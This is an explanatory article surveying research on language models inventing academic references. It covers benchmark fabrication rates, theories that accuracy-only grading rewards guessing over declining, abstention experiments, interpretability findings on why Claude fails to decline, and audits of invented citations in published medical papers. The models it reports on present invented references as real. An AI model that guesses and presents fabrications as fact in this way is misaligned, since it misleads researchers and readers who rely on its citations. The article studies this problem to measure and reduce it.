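GPT-5 came seventh. Its overall rate has a margin of error of 2.4 points, so the true rate could be above or below half. If "invalid" meant the same as "fabricated", Mallett's headline would be roughly right for GPT-5 in this test, and clearly right with search and reasoning on.

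The prompt made fabricated references likely because it required an exact number of "realistic and credible references" and ruled out an empty list, so a model could not decline without violating the instructions. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of how often these models fabricate references when people use them for writing.

Counting each title once would raise GPT-5's share of invalid references from 51% to about 67%, by a rough calculation. When the researchers repeated a request, about half of its valid references were repeats, compared with 4% of its invalid ones. Ettien and colleagues' rates rose for the same reason when they counted each reference once.

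### What the program counts as invalid

The program looked for each title in DBLP (a database of computer science papers), then in Google Scholar and on the open web. It scored the closest match from 0 to 1, based on how few characters would have to change to make the two titles identical. It counted the reference as valid if the score was above 0.9.

The procedure ignored authors, year and journal. The reference that credits Harlow and Petrov's article to Moreau and Lindqvist would pass, although Walters and Wilder would call it fabricated. "Sleep and appetite of hospital nurses working night shifts" differs from the real title by seven characters out of 58, so by the simplest version of the calculation it would score 0.88 and fail, although a reader could easily find the article.

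Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and agreed with the program on 392, which suggests that the program rarely missed works that exist. But the checkers may also have counted real papers with garbled titles as invalid, as the team did in a separate survey of published papers. The 50.9% for GPT-5 may therefore include some references to real papers. It also excludes references with the right title but a wrong author or page number, so it isn't a total error rate either.

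Zhao and colleagues instead put doubtful references in a separate category. For plain requests to GPT-4o, their program labelled 24% of the references as existing, 28% as fabricated and 48% as unresolved. They then checked 35 unresolved references from all their models by hand and found 16 fabricated, 4 real and 15 still doubtful. If the same proportions hold for GPT-4o, about 50% of its references were fabricated and another 21% can't be classified. The sample is too small to show whether the true fabrication rate is above half, but the rate is probably well above the program's 28%.

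### Easy fields and recent years

The share of invalid references depended heavily on the field. Averaged over the 13 models, it ranged from 29% in computation and language to 80% in digital libraries. For DeepSeek, the best model overall, it was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the miscellaneous category of computer science.

The models' ranking also changed by field. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4's invalid share was less than half of GPT-5's, but in digital libraries it was slightly higher, at 97% against 93%. A librarian who tested the two models only on digital libraries would have picked the wrong one for most other fields.

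Grok 4 Fast got every reference in artificial intelligence wrong. The researchers found that the model had stitched most of the titles together from the example papers in the prompt. A prompt without examples might have given a different result.

The date of a reference mattered even more. Invalid references made up 28% of those the models dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025. All 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so they could have learned little about papers from 2025.

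Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. In the cardiology test, ChatGPT-5's invented references came late in the list. But that test covered a narrow question, where a model can run out of real papers to cite sooner than it would in a whole field of computer science.

### A search switch that changed little

Turning on search and step-by-step reasoning changed the share of invalid references by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models. The share fell by almost eight points for ERNIE and rose by 16 for GPT-5 and 19 for UI-TARS. Xu and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the models' knowledge of the literature, not from how people prompt them.

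That conclusion is weaker because the models may not have searched. Xu and colleagues reached all of them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and they caution that its switches may not match the search tools in the companies' own products. Phi-4's rate changed by a hundredth of a point, as one would expect if the switch did nothing. The researchers also told the models to answer "based on your knowledge" of the field, which gave them little reason to search. Because the researchers always changed search and reasoning together, nobody can tell which of the two made GPT-5 worse.

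Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini gave more accurate references with search turned on. They chose 25 topics from much-cited guidelines on ear, nose and throat disorders, and asked three configurations of each chatbot for papers on them. They repeated the requests on three consecutive days and checked all 1,947 references returned. With search, 51% of ChatGPT-4.1's references were accurate, as were 41% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The four configurations without search, including these same two models, all did worse.

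Both results can be right because they measure different things. Pastucha and colleagues counted a reference as accurate if its authors and publication details were correct, even if it lacked a DOI. A model that copies these details from a web page will improve on this measure even if it invents as many titles as before, but GHOSTCITE's measure would not show the improvement. Guidelines are also easy to find online, since medical societies and hospitals often post them.

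Some of the errors look like bad copying. Pastucha and colleagues noticed that wrong author names often seemed to come from other works on the same page as the right names. Wrong DOIs sometimes differed from the correct ones only in the last digit. Completely false references were rarer, making up 1% to 22% of the references ChatGPT gave, depending on the version and the day.

### Ten models and a control

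Naser compared ten models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. He asked for references to influential papers in general and, separately, to advances from 2020 to 2025, and repeated every request three times. A program looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three databases and scored each match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. Naser called a reference hallucinated if it scored below 80.

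By that rule, the rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They also varied by subject, from 27% in artificial intelligence to 50% in structural engineering, whose journals are less often free to read online. Asking for recent work raised the rate by 12 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by up to 24 for the others.

The threshold of 80 was probably too strict. Naser used another language model with web search to check 75 references that scored from 65 to 79, and it classified 71 as real. More than half of the "hallucinated" references fall in that range. If they count as real, the rates drop to between 9% and 24%, and the combined rate for all ten models drops from 42% to 17%.

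The overall rates at both thresholds probably make the models' memory look better than it is. The 42% overall rate is lower than both the 55% for requests for foundational work and the 74% for requests for recent work, so the total must include other references. These most likely come from another set of prompts, in which Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to choose five, which is much easier than recalling papers from memory.

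This may have helped GPT-5 mini most. It gave only about three references per request, although it was asked for five from a list or at least eight from memory. Naser suggests that it may cite only when it is confident. But if it gave too few references mainly when asked to cite from memory, a larger share of its references came from the lists, and its 11.4% would partly reflect that mixture.

Naser also ran a control in which he told the models to explain the same topics without citing papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. He concludes that requests for references cause the fabrications and that the models do not tend to fabricate references on their own. But because the prompt prohibited references, the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions. To test whether models offer references unasked, he would have needed a prompt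 that did not mention them.

### Whether newer versions do better

The ten models Naser compared include two pairs of an older and a newer version, and two pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same generation. In the last column, scores of 65 and above count as real.

| Comparison | Hallucinated, strict rule | Hallucinated, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini (newer) | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% |
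| Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5 (newer) | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% |
| GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini (larger) | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout to Maverick (larger) | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% |

Under both rules, OpenAI's newer model did better than its older one, and Anthropic's newer model did worse. The size of OpenAI's improvement is uncertain because it shrinks from 34 points to 7 under the looser rule, and the candidate lists may account for part of those 7 points. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, did no better than GPT-4o mini under the looser rule, although it is a generation newer. In both comparisons between models of different sizes, the larger model did better.

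Naser speculates that Haiku got worse because its training data may have covered less of the academic literature, or because Anthropic may not have tested for accurate references during development and so not noticed the decline.

Pastucha and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini were generally better, but not consistently. The answers also changed a good deal from day to day. Each of the 25 topics came from a specific guideline paper, and ChatGPT correctly cited that paper for 16% to 72% of the topics, depending on the version and the day. No version did so on all three days for more than 20% of the topics. Someone who tests an old version one day and a new one the next may mistake this variation for progress.

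They also state in their abstract that topics with more citations had fewer errors. In their results section, they report that this relationship was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-4.0, the oldest version of ChatGPT they tested.

The clearest improvement in ChatGPT is still the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In Walters and Wilder's test, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

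### The chatbot that invented nothing

In February 2025, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista posed as a student and asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten academic references in each of five subjects, such as cardiology and art history (*Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, 2025). Neither Grok nor DeepSeek invented any of its 50 references. The share of references that were wrong or invented was 38% for ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini), 64% for Claude, 72% for Perplexity and 100% for Microsoft's Copilot.

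The student didn't say what kind of reference he wanted, and the chatbots gave different kinds. Four-fifths of Grok's references were to books, and its references were 21 years old on average. Perplexity gave mostly journal articles, and its references were under two years old on average, with nearly three-quarters dated 2025. Many of the books that several chatbots named were standard textbooks, which thousands of other works cite. Across all eight chatbots, 13% of the references to books were wrong or invented, compared with 78% of those to journal articles.

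So Grok did well partly because it gave easy references. That can't be the whole explanation, because up to ten of its references were articles, and it didn't fabricate those either. They may have been famous articles, such as the European heart guidelines that three of the chatbots cited.

Copilot's 100% comes from essentially one list of ten references, which it repeated in every subject with the same authors, years and page numbers, changing only the titles and journals. "Green, M. L., & Brown, T. J. (2013)" supposedly wrote about mechanical design, solar cells, blood vessels, French painting and social movements, always on pages 201 to 215 of volume 27.

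Grok lost its lead when researchers asked for something harder, such as when Seifi and Seyfi wanted only recent journal articles. *AI misuse of retracted literature* compared models on 93 questions about stem cells, and Grok 3 invented 15 articles while ChatGPT-4o invented five. Eleven of Grok's invented articles included an author, year and journal, while four of ChatGPT's had only a title.

Four of the tests show how the order changes. The first row gives the share of references that were invented or wrong, the second and third rows give the share that were invented, and the last row gives the share that were invalid.

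| Test | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Grok | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista | 38% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 12% |
| Ettien and colleagues | 71% | not tested | not tested | 27% | 63% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | 27% | 8% | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 80% | 22% | 59% |

Claude did worse than ChatGPT in the first test and much better in the second and fourth. Perplexity, which isn't in the table, went from 3% in the librarians' test to 72% in the student's. The versions differ from row to row, so new models, rather than new questions, may explain some of these changes.

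DeepSeek is the most consistent. It did better than OpenAI's model in all three tests in the table that included both. *AI in conjunctivitis research* also favors DeepSeek, reporting hallucination rates of 7% for DeepSeek and 13% for ChatGPT. But in Naser's audit, DeepSeek came third, behind GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

Even a single model's rate can vary widely between studies. GPT-4o mini's rates ranged from 8% in McCavitt and colleagues' test on hip fractures to 45% in Naser's audit under the strict rule. The range extends to 71% if the librarians' result for ChatGPT came mostly from that model.

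## Why a model invents a reference instead of declining

Models can decline to give a reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none for most of the questions in the rosacea study, but most of the models tested so far supplied references almost every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

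Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which covers a wrong page number as well as an invented article. They argue that models learn to produce such falsehoods even from text that contains none, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

### Judging a statement and writing one

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare how well a model writes after this stage with how well it does an easier task, judging whether a finished statement is valid. They prove that if a well-calibrated model judges badly, it must also make errors when it writes.

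For the proof, they divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Half of the judging test consists of statements like those in the training text, and the other half of errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training because it assigns a probability to every statement. It passes a statement as valid if that probability is higher than a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The result is an inequality:

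> errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in judging − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

An example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose a model accepts 10% of the possible errors as valid. Each of these has a probability above the cutoff, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model writes. Suppose it also rejects valid statements that account for 10% of the training text. A calibrated model produces statements below the cutoff about as often as they appear in the training text, so they make up about another 10% of its output. Nearly all of that share is errors, because each valid statement below the cutoff has a tiny probability and errors far outnumber valid statements. A model that misjudges 10% of the test therefore makes errors in about 20% of its writing.

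The two subtracted terms are usually small. The first is small when a question has few valid answers and many wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers. The second, δ, is the gap between how often statements above the cutoff occur in the training text and how often the model produces them. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps this gap small, because a model with a large gap could predict its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

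A model that is poorly calibrated in this sense can avoid these errors. One that always answers "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and declines the rest. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable. The inequality sets a minimum error rate for a model that has only been pretrained. That minimum may not apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI trains it further before release, which can change its calibration.

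### Articles that appear only once

The minimum error rate is highest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't reveal another person's. For such facts, the error rate depends on how much the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of facts that appear exactly once.

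Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million references, and 20 million of them are to articles mentioned nowhere else in the text. If someone collected more references from the same sources, about one in five would be to an article that the training text never mentions. Now suppose users ask what page these articles start on, and ask about each article as often as the sources mention it. The model has had no chance to learn the answer to about a fifth of the questions. If it always answers, it will get nearly all of those wrong.

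The theorem subtracts small corrections from this 20%. With 999 possible wrong page numbers, the correction for lucky guesses and valid alternatives is 0.2 percentage points. A statistical correction, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N references, subtracts another 1.5 points. With at least 99% probability, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18.3% of the page numbers wrong. With only 10,000 references, the statistical correction would be 90 points and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method would get no more than about 20.1% wrong in the larger example, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

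The theorem applies only partly to references. A page number is close to arbitrary, but an author tends to keep writing on the same topics, and a journal's volume number usually follows from the year. The theorem also counts a reference with one wrong page number as an error, just like an invented article. Any minimum it sets for references therefore applies to the combined rate of incorrect and fabricated references, not to the fabrication rate alone.

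Most of the other assumptions make the floor cautious, because real training text contains mistakes and people can state a fact in several ways, both of which should lead to more errors. *Innovation* (2026) points to a more basic limitation in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as whatever the source of the training text can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it gave a correct reference that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by defining errors separately from the training text.

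### Well-known papers

If the account is right, a model should describe an article more accurately when its training text mentions the article often. Outsiders can't count those mentions, so *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) uses Google Scholar citation counts instead. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. An extended version, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, reports that 15 of the 100 references were accurate, 68 led to real papers but had errors, and 17 were invented.

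He then measured how closely each reference to a real paper resembled the correct entry. The similarity increased with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75), which explained 56% of the variation. Similarity began to improve markedly at about 90 citations and was nearly perfect for many papers with more than about 1,200.

Niimi describes papers above the upper threshold as memorised almost word for word. But three of the four faulty references he prints are to papers well above it, with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The last of these references merges several works. GPT-4.1 listed the authors correctly for a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a type of image-generating model, but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. That phrase appears in neither of the two similar papers by the same lead author. Niimi compares this to a memory network in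 which two similar stored patterns merge into a false third one. He offers this as an analogy, not as proof of what happens inside GPT-4.1.

The correlation also gives no evidence about invention, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citation count. Niimi did compare all 100 references by splitting them at 818 citations. He gave accurate references 2 points, those with errors 1 and invented ones 0, and the averages were 1.245 above the split and 0.725 below it. However, the invented references seem to have been put in the lower group by default. If all 17 were, the real papers in that group averaged about 1.09, and the invented ones account for most of the gap.

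Niimi's data show that GPT-4.1 describes much-cited papers more accurately, but not that it invents fewer references on topics with many such papers. The Deakin results for depression and the two rarer disorders suggest that it does. Niimi's prompt also left the model little room to decline. He let it leave single details blank, but asked for five papers and told it not to explain anything.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* avoids the problem of missing citation counts by starting from 931 real papers. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author and asked for the full BibTeX entry, with search turned on. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for much-cited ones. The researchers conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory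 even when they can search.

Part of the drop must have another cause. GPT-5's accuracy on papers about artificial intelligence fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although its training data ended before 2025. The authors attribute this to search engines, which may not have indexed the newest papers yet.

### Why numbers go wrong more often than titles

In the Deakin study, GPT-4o got DOIs, volumes and page numbers wrong far more often than titles. Niimi found a similar pattern when he checked seven details in the 68 references with errors. Titles and first authors became more accurate as citation counts rose, even among less-cited papers. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volumes and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers.

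Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a paper's title and first author in lectures, blogs and other papers, but rarely give the volume or pages outside a reference list, so the numbers appear less often in the training text. This is plausible, but Niimi didn't count how often each detail appears there, and titles are also easier to predict from the topic.

Part of the difference comes from how researchers count errors. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each digit of an eight-digit PMID right, independently of the others, the whole number will be right only 66% of the time, and a single wrong digit makes it useless. A ten-word title with the same chance for each word would be entirely right even less often, 60% of the time. But a title with one wrong word usually still leads to the article, and many checkers accept it as a near match. DOIs, like PMIDs, must be exactly right,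 and they are often longer.

The accuracy of the year, however, had no relation to the citation count in Niimi's sample (r = 0.04). He suggests that the model estimates the year from the period when research on the topic was most active. It may instead mix up versions of the same work, since a paper may appear as a preprint one year and in a journal the next. His data can't separate the two explanations.

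### What a guess is worth

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test includes a question about which article first reported some effect, and the model's best candidate has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, a guess earns 0.3 points on average. Declining earns 0, so guessing would be worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses one point, however, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model does better by declining. The table shows the average score for a guess under several penalties.

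| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Guessing pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its rubric can still rate such an answer below one with false statements. They also cite a case in which the usual score favours the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors.

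This shows that the tests reward guessing, but not that they cause models to invent references. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose training data, methods and finished models by their scores, so guessing becomes more common. They didn't train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical". None of the ten tests is specifically about references, so a habit of guessing on other questions would have to carry over to them.

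The preprint includes an OpenAI chart that provides some indirect evidence. Before GPT-4's later training, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. But that training changed many things at once, so the chart can't isolate the effect of grading.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing and the grader doesn't deduct points for errors, guessing still has a higher expected score than declining.

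### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing tests to penalise wrong answers or give credit for declining, and to state the scoring rule in each question. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for a mistake and decline when the penalty is large.

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. When the questions stated no rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, it improved the score of every model at every penalty. (When declining was against the rules, the model chose the better of its two answers instead.)

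The models declined more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined whether models follow the stated rule. The main test, published in November, covered 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When told to decline if their chance of being right was below 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they declined 91%.

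Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should also have made the models decline more often. The rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 without it. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. In eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold changed the rate by at most 4.8 points with the extra line.

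The extra line also made the small models decline many questions they could have answered correctly. At a threshold of 50%, they answered only 7% of the questions, although they got 35% to 61% right when they had to answer. If this carries over to references, a prompt that makes a model decline more often may remove many real references along with the invented ones. But both tests used short factual questions, and Moon's models are much smaller than the ones in ChatGPT.

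The wording and the reward for declining may matter more than the penalty for errors. *I-CALM* (2026) tested payoffs stated in the prompt and, according to Moon's summary, found that the reward for declining had a far larger effect than the penalty.

Training might work where instructions fail, but the results so far are mixed. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 17% of the questions at a new threshold of 30% and 31% at 50%, although it should answer fewer questions at a stricter threshold. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better, scoring above zero at a threshold of 75% it hadn't seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training models to follow such thresholds, and notes that an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour for different targets. *Mitigating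 LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach, in which risk tolerance is an input to the model.

### Asking the model who wrote it

A model can decline at the right moments only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes answers that are probably right from those that aren't. GPT-4o seems to have one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the model's confidence in an answer predicted whether it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty and other possible predictors.

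Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, including Kalai, had looked for a similar signal in references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023). They had six models list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if a Bing search for its exact wording found nothing. Four experts who checked 100 of the titles agreed with these labels at least 99% of the time. By this measure, GPT-3.5 invented 59.6% of its titles and GPT-4 invented 46.8%.

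The researchers then asked each model about its own titles. In the direct version, they asked ten times whether the work existed and counted how often the model answered yes. In the indirect version, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who had written it. A model should give the same authors each time for a real article that appears often in the training text, but for the invented "Night work and eating patterns among ward staff", it might name Harlow and Lindqvist the first time, Moreau the second and someone else the third.

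Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4. If given a real title and an invented one, each picked at random, either method would rate the real one as more credible about 88% of the time. With GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for the authors worked better than asking directly. None of the methods worked for the smallest Llama 2 model.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a real paper if the model has learned its title but not its authors.

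Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the fault may lie partly in how models generate text, not only in what they have learned. GPT-4 often gave inconsistent authors for a title it had just presented as real, so it contained information that could have stopped it from listing the title. The study covered only models from 2023 and computer science titles, but a later result is consistent with its conclusion. When Naser repeated each request three times, 88.9% of the references that a model gave at least twice were real, compared with 58% of all references.

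### A familiar name

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out what makes it answer or decline. Their method breaks this activity down into "features", patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. They could test whether a feature affected the answer by strengthening or weakening it.

Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Familiar names activate other features, which suppress that default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar to the model and it declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When they artificially strengthened the features for known names and answers in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

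The same thing seems to happen with papers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. It declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known names, although the model couldn't reliably name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined for Karpathy too.

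This is the most direct evidence of why a model sometimes fails to decline, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the answer changed too. It also complicates the argument about grading. Claude had learned in later training to decline by default, and it made the error because a familiar name switched that default off. Grading could still influence how easily this happens, but the experiment didn't test that.

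The researchers warn that they found only part of the mechanism. Many of their interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Michael Jordan. The paper it attributed to Karpathy is real, but he didn't write it. Most tests of ChatGPT involve requests for references on a topic, not by a named person. A familiar topic may suppress the default in the same way, which would explain why models seldom decline such requests, but the Karpathy example doesn't test this.

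## Invented references in published papers

Authors can delete invented references before they submit a paper, and reviewers and editors may notice those the authors missed. Two audits published in May 2026 each examined about 2.5 million papers for invented references that remained. Both found a steep rise since 2023, but their rates for PubMed Central, a free archive of medical journal articles, differ by a factor of about 20.

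Court filings and a 2026 report by the accounting firm KPMG have also contained invented references, but science has the databases needed to count them on this scale.

### Subtracting the errors that came before ChatGPT

The higher estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). (The lead author, Zhenyue Zhao, is not the Zhao who tested GPT-4o with restricted publication years.) The team collected 111 million references from papers dated 2020 to 2025 in PubMed Central and three preprint collections. Preprints are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review.

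A program looked up each title in the databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and accepted matches that differed by up to 10% by its measure. "Sleep and appetite in hospital nurses on rotating shifts", the blended version of Harlow and Petrov's title, would pass as real because it differs from the true title by only 8%. GPT-4o mini then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and repaired titles that the software had extracted badly. The team searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that still had no match. They accepted a title if Google Scholar had a record of the work or if at least three papers cited it, so an invented reference that several authors have copied can count as real.

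The references left over are not all invented. Some belong to obscure or foreign-language publications that the databases lack, and such references existed long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen since November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Their model of whether a reference is unmatched has this form:

> unmatched = constant + effect of the month + effect of the cited journal + remaining variation

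The journal term is there because some journals are always harder to find than others, and authors may change which journals they cite over time. The month term is the excess over November 2022.

Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 references had no match in November 2022 and 50 had none in August 2025, with the same mix of journals. The team would attribute the excess of 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%, to language models. About 60% of the unmatched references would then be invented, but the method doesn't show which ones.

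To test this, eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In each collection, the share they judged not to exist agreed with the estimate, within the margin of error.

| Collection | Main subjects | Excess unmatched, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
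| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025, so the team extended the trend to December with an exponential curve and estimated 146,932 invented references for the year. The method is not precise enough to justify six digits. Almost two-thirds of the August estimate comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked only a random tenth of the papers. The sample averages fewer than 300,000 references per month, and 0.27% of that is about 800, so the team must have multiplied the result by ten. SSRN's high rate is also less certain than the others, because 767 invented references at a rate of 1.91% implies a total of only about 40,000 references that month.

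Papers in which at least half the references had no match became only slightly more common, while papers with a few unmatched references increased much faster. The team concludes that most of the invented references are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a small number of worthless ones.

### Famous names on papers they never wrote

An invented reference often credits a real person with work that doesn't exist. Last year, one such reference attributed an article that nobody had written to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn papers.

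Names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to belong to a researcher whom Zhao and colleagues could identify. The researchers they did identify from invented references tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common in the invented references. This fits the way a model produces references without looking them up, by picking likely names.

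Researchers who cited these works tended to be less established. On arXiv, the last authors on papers with unmatched references had published 62.1% less before 2023 than those on similar papers without them. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27.4%. Small teams and single authors also had higher rates of unmatched references, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

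The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. If a chatbot suggested those too, it affects who gets credit much more than the invented references alone indicate, but the audit can't show where any real reference came from.

### 4,046 references in medical journals

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models on gaps in published papers, became interested in the subject after his own mistake. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese newspaper, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference. A journal editor still found one that the chatbot had added.

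His team's audit, published as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026, covers 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), those papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PMID.

A program compared each reference with the record under its PMID. If they didn't match, it applied several filters to rule out harmless causes such as shortened titles, then searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. References that it couldn't find in any of them counted as fabricated, and the rest as real references with the wrong PMID.

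The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). The University of Eastern Finland, where a co-author works, gives the same count. The figure of 4,406 in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) appears to be a misprint.

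| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Of the affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had more. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an extreme case, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists. In another case, two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects such as gene editing and gut bacteria. This suggests a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to researchers.

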